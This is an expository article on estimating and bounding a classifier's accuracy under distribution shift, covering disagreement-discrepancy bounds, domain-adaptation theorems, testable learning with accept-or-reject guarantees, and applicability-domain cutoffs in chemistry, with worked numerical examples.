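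Reweighting makes the estimate less certain. With 1,000 labelled source images, the standard deviation rises from about 0.9 points for ordinary accuracy to about 3.4 for reweighted accuracy, because 100 night images now carry 70% of the weight. If the source had no night images, the method couldn't estimate accuracy at night. It also needs features that capture the shift. Baek and colleagues describe one such method, by Chen and colleagues (2021), as assuming prior knowledge about the shift, and Roschewitz and Glocker left it out of their trial because it requires extra information that their datasets don't contain.

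### Looking for the worst plausible answer

If the hospital uses the estimate to decide whether to rely on the network, overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. Mishra and Liu (2025) write in *ODD* that the usual estimators have low errors on average but often overestimate accuracy, especially under large shifts. They build on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) that is designed to give a lower limit on accuracy instead of a best guess.

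The method trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the first network on source inputs and to disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. The critic stands in for the unknown right answers. If even a critic looking for disagreement finds little, the right answers presumably don't differ much from the network's predictions either. The difference between the two rates of disagreement is the disagreement discrepancy:

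Δ = disagreement on the target − disagreement on the source

and, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + Δ + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

where n and m are the numbers of source and target examples. Suppose the source error is 10% and the critic disagrees with the network on 3% of source inputs and 28% of target inputs, so that Δ is 25 points. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 5%, the last term is 2.7 points. The target error is then at most 37.7%, so accuracy is at least about 62%. With only 1,000 examples from each, the last term would be 8.7 points and the limit about 56%.

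Mishra and Liu argue that the critic is trained to disagree with the network more than necessary where the two distributions overlap. If an X-ray from the second hospital looks just like many from the first, the critic is still trained to disagree with the network on it, while agreeing on the similar source images. But the network learned from labelled examples of this kind, so there is no reason to expect it to do worse on them at the new hospital. Mishra and Liu therefore train a discriminator to estimate the probability that an input came from the target, and weight each target input in the disagreement objective by that probability. An input that could equally well have come from either hospital gets a weight of one half, and one that is clearly new gets a weight close to one.

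If this lowers the discrepancy in the example from 25 to 17 points, the guaranteed accuracy rises from 62% to 70%. Mishra and Liu report that the refined limits were closer to the true accuracy on several real datasets and remained reliable. The improvement comes from finding a less extreme critic since, as they point out, the formula is no tighter for a given critic. It also requires the additional assumption that the network is at least as accurate on target inputs as on source inputs in the region of overlap.

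The guarantee covers sampling error, but it holds only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the right answers, which nobody can confirm without target labels. Mishra and Liu think this assumption is reasonable because the right answers aren't chosen to maximize a particular network's errors. But training may fail to find a critic with a large enough discrepancy, and then the limit is too optimistic.

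The formula above also assumes that each input has the same correct label in the source and the target. If it doesn't, the limit on the error needs another term, the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on the source and target together. Computing this term requires target labels, so in practice Mishra and Liu set it to zero. In the earlier example of flipped cat and dog labels, the inputs have the same distribution in the source and the target, so a critic can't disagree more on the target than on the source, and Δ is zero. For a network with 95% accuracy on the source, the method would put the target error at no more than 5% plus the sampling term, but the actual error is 95%.

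## What can be proved about accuracy from the distance alone

The term that Mishra and Liu set to zero comes from a 2010 theorem that links target error to a distance between source and target. A simpler bound omits that term, but it holds only under covariate shift.

### The bound from total variation

Under covariate shift, the accuracy drop is Q(M) − P(M), where M is again the set of inputs that the network gets wrong. No event's probability can differ between P and Q by more than the total variation, and landing in M is one such event, so

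target error ≤ source error + TV(P, Q)

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the bound holds for every classifier. If the correct labels can also change, the bound needs another term. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of university slides, adds the average difference between the source and target labels over the source inputs. For the flipped cat and dog labels, this term is 1, so the bound allows an error of 100%.

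Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that total variation can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. For example, two collections of photographs rarely share an image, so a direct count would put their total variation at 1 even if both came from the same camera.

The total variation distance also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a network takes d independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution, and the shift raises each by 0.1. The total variation distance is then 2Φ(0.05√d) − 1, which is 0.04 for one input, 0.38 for 100, 0.84 for 784 (the pixels of a small digit image) and almost 1 for 10,000. A shift that is barely noticeable in any single input can therefore make the bound uninformative for a large image.

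### Two shifts of the same size

Even if we know the total variation exactly, we still know little about how much the accuracy will change. Suppose the source inputs follow N(0,1), the correct answer is "yes" above 0, and a network has learned to answer "yes" above 0.2. It errs only on inputs between 0 and 0.2, which make up 7.9% of the source.

If the inputs move to N(2,1), the total variation is 0.683 and the bound allows an error of up to 76.2%. But the error falls to 1.3%, the share of new inputs that lie between 0 and 0.2.

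Suppose instead that the target moves 68.3% of the total probability from outside that interval to inside it, adding it in proportion to the density already there. The total variation is again 0.683, and the error is 7.9% + 68.3% = 76.2%, which exactly equals the bound.

| | Move to N(2,1) | Mass added between 0 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 2 | 1.07 |
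| Wasserstein distance | 2 | 0.56 |
| Target error | 1.3% | 76.2% |

The bound can't be lowered for all shifts of this size, because one of them reaches it. For the others, it is only an upper limit. Switching to the Kullback-Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance doesn't help here, because the shift that ruins accuracy is the smaller of the two shifts by both measures.

### A distance restricted to a class of classifiers

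Total variation counts every difference between P and Q, including differences that no classifier of the kind in use could turn into mistakes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues therefore restrict the distance to a class of classifiers H, such as all linear classifiers, with two possible answers. For every classifier h in the class, they prove that

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d(P, Q) + λ

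The middle term is the largest change, between source and target, in how often two classifiers from the class disagree:

½d(P, Q) = max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h and h′ in H

The last term is the smallest combined error that any one classifier in the class achieves:

λ = min (source error of h + target error of h), over all h in H

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement there. That disagreement exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, since λ is the sum of the source and target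 errors of h*.

A hospital can estimate the source error from its labelled source data and ½d from unlabelled inputs. It can't estimate λ without target labels, because λ includes an error on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to rely on a classifier trained on the source. In their experiment on product reviews, they assume that λ is negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for every product.

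The choice of H involves a trade-off between ½d and λ. If H contains every possible classifier, λ is zero under covariate shift with unambiguous labels, but ½d equals the total variation, so the bound reduces to the simple one. A smaller class makes ½d smaller, but λ may grow because the class may not contain a classifier that is accurate on both distributions.

In the example above, let H be all rules that answer "yes" above some threshold. Two such rules disagree on the interval between their thresholds, so ½d is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any interval. For the move to N(2,1), the interval with the largest difference runs from 1 upwards and holds 15.9% of the source and 84.1% of the target. For the added mass, it runs from 0 to 0.2. Both differences are 68.3 points, and λ is zero because a threshold of 0 is always right. The theorem therefore gives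 the same bound of 76.2% for both shifts.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) describes two refinements. One, from earlier work, fixes h as the network being evaluated and varies only the other classifier, f. For the shift to N(2,1), the worst f always answers "no". It disagrees with the network on 96.4% of the target and 42.1% of the source, and this difference of 54.3 points lowers the bound to 62.3%.

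The other refinement, his own, replaces the source error and the distance with one quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

max (share of target inputs on which h and f disagree − source error of f), over all f in H

Adding λ gives a bound on the target error. The rule that always outputs "no" has a source error of 50%, so the bound for the move to N(2,1) drops to 96.4% − 50% = 46.4%.

| Bound on the target error | Move to N(2,1) | Mass added between 0 and 0.2 |
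|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Disagreements between any two classifiers | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Disagreements with the given network | 62.3% | 76.2% |
| Shift multiaccuracy error | 46.4% | 76.2% |
| Actual error | 1.3% | 76.2% |

The refined bounds are better because, besides the distance between the inputs, they use the network's own answers and, for the last bound, the source labels. They are still far above the actual error for the harmless shift. All except the first also need a value for λ, and Stavropoulos notes that this requirement is unavoidable in the worst case.

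### Two targets with the same inputs

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether a better learning algorithm could work without some of these conditions. They considered any method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to produce a classifier for the target.

Their main construction uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and are all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points form the target. With 500 points of each kind, any interval contains nearly equal shares of the source and the target, so ½d is only 0.002 for threshold rules. The target points could all be labelled 1 or all be labelled 0. Both labellings satisfy covariate shift, because no point occurs in both the source and the target, so no point changes its label.

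The learner sees the same data in either case. Whatever classifier it produces, each answer that is right for one target is wrong for the other, so the two errors add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. More source labels or more unlabelled target data wouldn't help. If the labels are all 1, λ is 99.8% and the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues correctly permits an error of 100%, although a hospital that looked only at ½d would have seen almost no shift.

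A similar construction shows that covariate shift and a small λ aren't enough either if the distance is large. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that a general guarantee requires both a small distance and a small λ. Together these two conditions are also sufficient, so assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

They also show how reweighting can fail. In their example, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. The classifiers output 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. On the source, the best threshold is 0.7, which gives 90% accuracy. If the target keeps the source's labels, this classifier gets every target input wrong, while one trained on reweighted source data gets them all right. If the target labels are 0 instead, the results are reversed, even though the unlabelled data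 are the same.

These theorems concern training a classifier for the target. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for estimating the accuracy of an existing classifier, which looks easier. Even with full knowledge of the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs, it is impossible to determine the target accuracy of every classifier unless the assumptions about the shift leave only one possibility for the target labels.

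The proof starts with two possible sets of target labels that give the label 1 different probabilities on some inputs. It uses a classifier that answers 0 where 1 is more probable under the first set than under the second, and 1 where it is less probable. This classifier has a higher error under the first set, but the estimator has the same data in both cases. The proof depends on being able to choose the classifier. A classifier that was right on half the even-numbered points would have an accuracy of 50% under either labelling, so it could be assessed without any target labels.

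The ambiguity also arises with ordinary labels. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with two bell curves, but coughing patients give a simpler example. Suppose that half the patients at one hospital have flu, and that 90% of the patients with flu cough, as do 30% of the others. A classifier that answers "flu" for everyone who coughs is 80% accurate there. Overall, 60% of patients cough at the first hospital and only 36% at a second.

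Under label shift, the share of flu patients must have fallen to 10%, since 90% × 0.1 + 30% × 0.9 = 36%. The classifier's accuracy is then 90% × 0.1 + 70% × 0.9 = 72%. Under covariate shift, a coughing patient still has a 75% chance of having flu, and one who doesn't cough still has an 87.5% chance of not having it. The accuracy is then 75% × 0.36 + 87.5% × 0.64 = 83%. So accuracy falls by eight points under label shift and rises by three under covariate shift, and the share of patients who cough isn't enough to tell which shift occurred.

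Garg and colleagues claim that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier in their example. This claim is too strong, apparently because of a sign error in the derivation. If the classes are equally common in the source, a threshold halfway between the two bell curves has the same error under both assumptions. The theorem still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

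The theorems rule out a method that works without assuming some regularity in the shift, but they don't show that estimates usually fail. The example of the odd and even points was built to make estimation hard, by giving neighbouring inputs opposite labels, whereas two X-rays that look nearly alike usually have the same diagnosis. Real shifts are more regular than the theorems assume, which is why estimators based on confidence were off by only one or two percentage points on mild shifts.

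### Assumptions that restore prediction

Under covariate shift, if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source, the source determines the label probabilities for all target inputs. The reweighting formula from the previous section then gives the exact target accuracy, provided both input distributions are known.

Even if the source and target overlap, the overlap may be too small to help in practice. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that their examples still work if the source produces the missing points with some tiny probability. If an even-numbered point turned up once in a billion source examples, a training set of a million would almost certainly contain none. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples needed for learning grows without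 limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

A limit on the density ratio makes the overlap useful. If no input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source, then

target error ≤ B × source error

With a source error of 2% and a B of 3, the target error is at most 6%. The limit B has to hold only for the inputs that the network gets wrong. In the earlier example, those inputs lie between 0 and 0.2. After the move to N(2,1), they are at most 0.20 times as common, so the error is at most 1.6%, close to the actual 1.3%. When the shift instead adds mass to that interval, they are 9.6 times as common, which gives the full 76.2%. This bound distinguishes the two shifts, which total variation could not, but it requires knowing where the network errs as well as how the inputs have changed.

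Under label shift, the hospital only has to find the new class frequencies. In the flu example, it can solve for them from the share of patients who cough. This works only if the classes produce different inputs. If 30% of patients coughed whether or not they had flu, the share who coughed would be 30% no matter how many had flu.

The hospital can sometimes rule out an assumption. If only 20% of patients coughed, label shift alone couldn't be the cause, because at least 30% of patients would cough under any mix of the two classes. But a rate of 36% is compatible with both assumptions, and choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that the second hospital screens healthy people.

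Narrower assumptions can justify particular estimators. Garg and colleagues prove, for example, that thresholded confidence estimates accuracy correctly for certain linear classifiers when the shift changes only how often a misleading shortcut agrees with the label. They also extend reweighting to features, provided the features contain everything relevant to the label.

Features can make two datasets look alike by discarding information. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) bounds the error on the target using a measure of how far the source and target fail to overlap in a network's features. It also analyses the error caused by features losing information about the label. For example, features that ignore colour can't distinguish ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. If the source has mostly ripe tomatoes and the target mostly unripe ones, the distance between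 their features may be zero while most answers on the target are wrong. Measuring this error requires target labels.

### How useful the bounds are for deep networks

For deep networks, the guarantees have so far been too loose to use. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found them all vacuous, meaning that the error they permit is too high to rule anything out. Much of the looseness came from the terms that account for finite samples, especially where these interact with the measure of shift.

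The sampling term in the theorem of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues shows the scale of the problem. To replace ½d by its estimate from m unlabelled examples of each distribution, the bound has to add

4√((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The experiment on product reviews used linear classifiers with 1,600 features, for which V is 1,601, and had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews and a δ of 5%, the term is 9.7, although an error can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews of each type.

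Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues say they had too little data for meaningful numbers. They left out the sampling term and approximated the distance with a linear discriminator. Even then, the distance alone was well above one half for some product types. But classifiers trained on reviews from more distant product types made more errors on clothing reviews. So the distance used in the theory was useful for ranking sources, even though the bound gave no information about the actual error.

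A discriminator can also underestimate the distance, and the bound is not guaranteed to hold if the value used is too low. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) report in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that all known algorithms for computing such distances take exponential time, even for linear classifiers, so they study tests that may reject the new data.

The distance is less informative for larger networks. In the tissue study by Guan and Zhou, a discriminator almost perfectly separated the images of both outside hospitals from the reference images. If the class contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the images that the discriminator labels "target", ½d is close to 1 for both hospitals. The bound then allows any error at either hospital, although the network's performance fell at only one.

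Researchers have tried to tighten the guarantees by using properties of the trained network. Breitholtz and Johansson greatly improved them by combining each bound with PAC-Bayes analysis, which considers the average error of a random family of classifiers instead of the worst case over the whole class.

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, instead divide the space of labelled examples into K cells such that the network's loss varies by at most ε within each cell that contains training examples. Movements within a cell then count as no shift at all. If the loss never exceeds L and there are n examples from each distribution, their bound is

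target loss ≤ training loss + L × D + 2ε + 3L√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))/n)

Here D is the sum over all cells of the difference between the share of source examples and the share of target examples that fall in each cell. Smaller cells lower ε but raise K. The cells divide inputs together with their labels, so computing D for a real target would require its labels or an assumption about them.

Zou and colleagues then link ε to the flatness of the loss. A network has reached a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise its training loss. They prove an upper limit on ε that is smaller for flatter minima, but only for networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. They acknowledge that there is still no theorem for more general networks.

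In Zou and colleagues' experiments with a four-layer network on rotated digits, networks at flatter minima were more accurate at angles they had not trained on. This held across four training methods and agrees with the theory, but it is a correlation and doesn't test whether the bound is close to the actual loss. They compare their bound with an older one only on synthetic data, where the older bound grew with the size of the model and theirs did not. That comparison used 500 training points and 1,000 cells. With these numbers and a δ of 5%, the last term of their formula is five times the largest possible loss. Reducing it to a tenth of the largest possible loss would take about 1.25 million training points.

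## Tests that accept or reject new data with a guarantee

A bound based on distance has to hold for the worst target at that distance. Klivans and colleagues instead proposed testable learning with distribution shift. Their algorithms check whether the target data at hand could make a certain kind of classifier fail, and may return no classifier.

### Soundness and completeness

The algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects the target data, or accepts them and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two requirements, each with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

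- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Without the second requirement, an algorithm could satisfy the first by rejecting everything. Klivans and colleagues assume nothing about how the target inputs are distributed. In the simplest version, however, they assume that one rule from a known class, such as all linear classifiers, correctly labels every source and target input. The lowest combined error of any rule in the class, λ, is therefore zero.

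Klivans and colleagues use algorithms that look only for differences between the two input distributions that could lead to wrong answers. An algorithm could also meet both requirements by checking that the distributions are equal, but they point out that even in simple cases this takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with d, the number of values that make up each input.

### Comparing averages

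One algorithm uses moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates, such as x₁, x₁² or x₁x₂x₃. The degree of a moment is the number of factors in the product. The algorithm computes all moments of the target inputs up to some degree and rejects the target data if any moment differs noticeably from the source's. Otherwise it fits a polynomial p to the source labels, coded as +1 and −1, and classifies each input by the sign of p.

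This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the source and target moments match up to degree 2k, two polynomials of degree k are as close on the target as on the source.

The correct rule f jumps from −1 to +1, so it is not a polynomial. Klivans and colleagues therefore need two more polynomials, one that never exceeds f and one that never falls below it. The average squared gap between these two must be small on the source. When the moments match, the gap is also small on the target, and since f lies between the two polynomials, p stays close to f there too. Wherever p has the wrong sign, (p − f)² is at least 1, so an average squared difference of 0.03 means that at most 3% of predictions are wrong.

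The number of moments grows quickly with the input size and the degree. Inputs of 100 numbers have 5,150 moments up to degree 2 and about 4.6 million up to degree 4. A digit image of 784 pixels has about 16 billion up to degree 4.

### Counting undecided inputs

The disagreement-region method checks how many target inputs fall where the training data leave the label undecided. Suppose a straight line through the origin separates two classes. The algorithm fits a line to the training data and works out how far the true line could be from it, given the amount of data. It then counts the target inputs on which at least two lines within that margin disagree, and rejects the target data if there are too many.

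For example, suppose the true direction is within 5 degrees of the fitted one. The possible lines then sweep out a double wedge that is 10 degrees wide on each side of the origin. The wedge covers 20 of the 360 degrees, so it contains 5.6% of a round Gaussian. Outside it, all the possible lines give the same label, so the classifier is right. Its error on any target therefore can't exceed the share of target inputs inside the wedge.

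| Target inputs | Share inside the wedge |
|---|---|
| Same distribution as the source | 5.6% |
| Stretched tenfold in every direction | 5.6% |
| Stretched tenfold across the fitted line | 0.6% |
| Stretched tenfold along the fitted line | 45.8% |

If the hospital tolerates an error of 10%, it can accept the first three targets but not the last. Stretching the data in every direction moves most inputs far from the training examples, but each input moves straight out from the origin, so it never crosses a line through the origin. The last two targets are rotated copies of each other, so they are equally far from the source in total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Wasserstein distance and Fréchet distance. The wedge distinguishes them because it depends on where the classifier could be wrong.

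The undecided region is much larger in high dimensions. With 784 numbers per input and the same margin of 5 degrees, it contains about 98.5% of a round Gaussian, because nearly every input lies within 5 degrees of the boundary. The classifier would still be wrong on at most 2.8% of the source, since only one of the possible boundaries is the true one. But the algorithm must count an input as undecided if any possible boundary gives it a different label. The training data would have to determine the direction to within about 0.14 degrees to bring the region back to 5.6%.

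The required number of labelled examples therefore grows in proportion to (d/ε)^1.5, apart from a logarithmic factor. For d = 784 and ε = 5%, (d/ε)^1.5 is about 2 million. The required number is that figure multiplied by the logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant.

The method fails if one class is so rare that the source data contain no examples of it. Suppose the boundary lies 10 units from the centre of a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The chance that a source input falls beyond it is about 10⁻²³, so every training label is "no" and the data don't show which direction the boundary is in. Nearly half of all source inputs are at least 10 units from the centre, and all of these are undecided because any of them could lie beyond the boundary. The algorithm would then reject the new data even without a shift.

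In such cases, Klivans and colleagues use moments to check that few target inputs lie far out in any direction. For example, if the average fourth power along every direction is 3, as it is in the source, at most 3/10⁴ = 0.03% of the target can lie beyond the boundary, so it is safe to answer "no" every time.

For linear classifiers and Gaussian source data, the combined method takes on the order of d^(log 1/ε) steps, while moment matching alone takes about d^(1/ε²). Ignoring constants, the combined method takes about 40,000 steps when d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and moment matching takes 10²⁰⁰.

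### What acceptance and rejection mean

If no rule in the class is right about every input, acceptance guarantees less. For moment matching, Klivans and colleagues prove that the error is at most 32λ + ε. If λ is 2%, that bound is 64% plus ε.

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a dependence on λ. If the target has the same inputs as the source but every label flips, as with the cats and dogs, completeness requires the algorithm to accept, and its classifier is wrong about nearly everything. The guarantee still holds, but λ is 100%, so it allows any error rate. A hospital's data can therefore pass the test even when concept shift makes the classifier inaccurate there.

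Rejection doesn't show that accuracy is low. The hospital would reject the data stretched along the fitted line because 45.8% of the inputs are undecided. But the true line can lie on only one side of the fitted line, so the error is at most 22.9%, and zero if the two lines coincide. Moment matching would also reject the earlier shift from N(0,1) to N(2,1) because the mean changes, even though that shift lowered the network's error.

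Completeness only requires the algorithm to accept when the two input distributions are identical, so an algorithm that rejects after a tiny, harmless change still meets the definition. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes the same problem in a related framework that tests assumptions about the training data, and notes that more tolerant versions exist. For linear boundaries through the origin, Klivans and colleagues can also make their algorithm accept a family of target distributions that have a mean of zero, the same variance in every direction, and a density with a single peak and thin tails.

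No efficient algorithm exists for some classes of rules. One is the class of monotone rules, where each input is a list of yes-or-no features and adding a feature can change the answer only from "no" to "yes". Another is the class of rules that answer "yes" inside some convex region. Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples for an error of at most 10%, when the number of features d is large enough. With 1,000 features, that would be about a trillion examples.

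### Neural networks and a tighter guarantee

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to networks that predict a quantity instead of a class. The paper gives the example of a model that learns to predict the risk of a car collision in a big city and is then used in the suburbs.

Their main algorithm describes each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs from both source and target, then fits a weighted sum of these similarities to the source labels. It next searches for the weighted sum whose average square grows most from source to target, and rejects the target data if that growth exceeds a small limit. If it accepts, two weighted sums that are close on the source must also be close on the target. This applies to the fitted predictor and the weighted sum that approximates the network in the class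 with the lowest combined loss on source and target.

If the algorithm accepts, the predictor's root-mean-square error on the target is at most

opt + λ + ε

where opt is the lowest error that any network in the class achieves on the source, and λ is as before. The guarantee also requires a limit on how extreme the target labels can be. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind is necessary, even though nobody can check it from unlabelled data.

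For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly between two fixed values, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The source inputs must be bounded and hypercontractive, which roughly means that polynomials of the inputs seldom take values far above their typical size. The algorithm also handles deeper networks, but much more slowly. For a broad class of smooth and piecewise linear units, each extra layer doubles the exponent in the running time, so going from two layers of weights to ten multiplies the exponent by 256.

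Even in the polynomial case, the proof uses a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to 1/ε¹². With an ε of 0.1, this is a trillion from each distribution, even if every other factor in the formula is set to 1. The test might work with far fewer, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. The algorithm also outputs its own weighted sum of similarities, so it doesn't certify a network that someone has already trained.

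Stavropoulos tightened the guarantee for classifiers by changing the soundness requirement. An accepted classifier must now have a shift multiaccuracy error (defined in the previous section) of at most ε. Its target error is then at most λ + ε, rather than λ + opt + ε as before. Suppose there is no shift and the best rule in the class has an error of 5%. Then λ is 10%, because it is the sum of that rule's source and target errors. The old guarantee allows an error of 15% + ε, and the new one allows 10% + ε.

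Stavropoulos's algorithm first trains a classifier with a low multiaccuracy error on the source. It then multiplies the classifier's answers by products of the input's coordinates and checks that the averages match between source and target. For linear classifiers and Gaussian source data, this takes about d^(1/ε²) steps. Stavropoulos also proves that any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent does, needs at least about d^(1/ε) steps. In the example with a d of 100 and an ε of 0.1, this lower bound is 10²⁰ steps, ignoring constants, far more than the 40,000 for the combined method. However, the combined method works only if some linear classifier is right about every input.

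### Certifying single predictions

A hospital may be able to decide on each new X-ray separately instead of accepting or rejecting them all together. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed a method that can abstain on individual inputs. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, the method must make few errors on the target and seldom abstain on the source, however the target inputs are distributed. This requirement does not limit how often the method abstains on the target, so if the new X-rays are unfamiliar enough, it may leave nearly all of them to the doctors.

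*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) gives a stronger guarantee for each prediction. Its learner certifies a prediction only if every rule in the class that fits all the training examples gives the same answer. If the class contains the correct rule, that rule also fits the examples, so every certified prediction is right. No learner with this guarantee can certify more inputs. In the example with data stretched along the fitted line, the learner could certify at least the 54.2% of inputs outside the wedge, although a test of the whole dataset would reject the data.

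A shift in the inputs can't make a certified prediction wrong, but it can make the learner certify fewer inputs. Balcan and colleagues prove limits on how many fewer for linear classifiers when the source and target distributions both have single-peaked densities with thin tails.

Klivans and colleagues show that any method for abstaining on single inputs also gives a method for accepting or rejecting the whole target, so abstaining is at least as hard computationally. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the reverse construction, which runs an accept-or-reject algorithm at many nodes of a tree and combines the results.

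*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead discards suspicious target inputs in rounds. Each round removes at least a fixed share of the original number of inputs, so if that share is 1%, the process ends within 100 rounds. The guarantee holds for any target distribution if the source distribution is hypercontractive.

### Why large networks are out of reach

Methods that look for disagreement need a class of rules small enough that the training data determine most labels. Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so of two networks that both fit all the training examples, one could label nearly any new X-ray "healthy" and the other could label it "ill". The learner of Balcan and colleagues would therefore certify almost nothing. A smaller class would help only if it still contained the correct rule.

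Stavropoulos shows that the same flexibility affects how many examples are needed. Under his definition, the number depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its rules can match random labels. His theorem guarantees that a given number of examples is enough only if the rules do poorly at matching random labels on that many inputs, but a large network can match them very well.

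One part of his method, the test that compares averages of the classifier's answers, does apply to finished networks, because it works for any classifier that the hospital can run on new inputs. If the new data pass, the network's target error is at most its source error plus λ and a term proportional to ε. The class of rules now only has to approximate the correct answers, so it can be much simpler than the network. But it must still contain one rule that is accurate at both hospitals, and suitable polynomials must exist above and below each of its rules. Such polynomials are known for classes such as linear classifiers and small decision trees, when the source data are Gaussian or consist of independent, evenly split yes-or-no features. X-ray pixels fit neither description, and if no linear classifier or small tree classifies X-rays accurately at both hospitals, λ is large and passing the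 test guarantees very little.

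## Cutoffs in use, and the dispute over a general threshold

Chemists, ecologists and safety engineers have to decide when to stop relying on a model, and they rarely have a test with a guarantee. Many set a cutoff on the distance from the training data, based on the model's errors on held-out data. Some of these cutoffs work well for one model and one kind of data, but a general threshold would have to work for every model and every kind of shift.

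### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists use models called quantitative structure-activity relationships to estimate from a molecule's structure whether it is likely to be toxic. The models are fitted to molecules that laboratories have already tested. A model fitted to small organic molecules may be useless for metal compounds, so its users need to know which molecules it covers. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, agreed on five principles for validating such models for use by regulators. One principle requires a defined domain of applicability, but none prescribes a distance or a cutoff for defining it.

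The applicability domain is the region of inputs in which users expect a model's error to stay within a stated tolerance. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, stress that this holds only on average, so a prediction inside the domain can have a larger error than one outside it. There is also no agreed way to draw the boundary. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, supplied domain estimates with models for 33 material properties and write that no single method has become standard in their field.

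### Choosing a cutoff from held-out clusters

In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure that sets the cutoff from data. Their models predict a number from a table of features, such as the strength of a steel from properties of its elements.

They begin with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each training example in the space of features and adds up the bumps. The total is high where training examples are crowded together. It is zero where none is close, because each bump has a limited width. The dissimilarity of a new input x is

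d(x) = 1 − (density at x) / (highest density at any training example)

The measure is 0 where training examples are densest and 1 where there are none nearby. Unlike the distance to the nearest example, it distinguishes an input close to one stray training example from an input close to many.

The procedure then needs examples of the model failing. Schultz and colleagues split the data at random into five parts, train on four and predict the fifth, which gives predictions for familiar inputs. They also sort the data into two or three clusters of similar examples and leave out one cluster at a time, so the model must predict a kind of material it has not trained on.

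They sort all these held-out predictions into groups by d and compute for each group

E = root-mean-square error / standard deviation of the training values

Always guessing the average would give an E of about 1. The team counts a group as inside the domain if E is below 1, so the model only has to do better than that guess. This cutoff is lenient, and users can set a stricter one.

Finally, the procedure tries different values of d as the cutoff and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted groups that are inside the domain, with recall, the share of groups inside the domain that the cutoff accepts. A user who worries more about wrongly accepted predictions can instead set a minimum precision.

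The team tested four types of model on five datasets. All the models were ensembles, including the random forest, which combines decision trees. The table gives the cutoffs.

| Data | Neural networks | Linear regressions | Support vector models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of impurities in metals | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Embrittlement of irradiated steel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
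| Friedman data (artificial) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steel strength | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Superconductors | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

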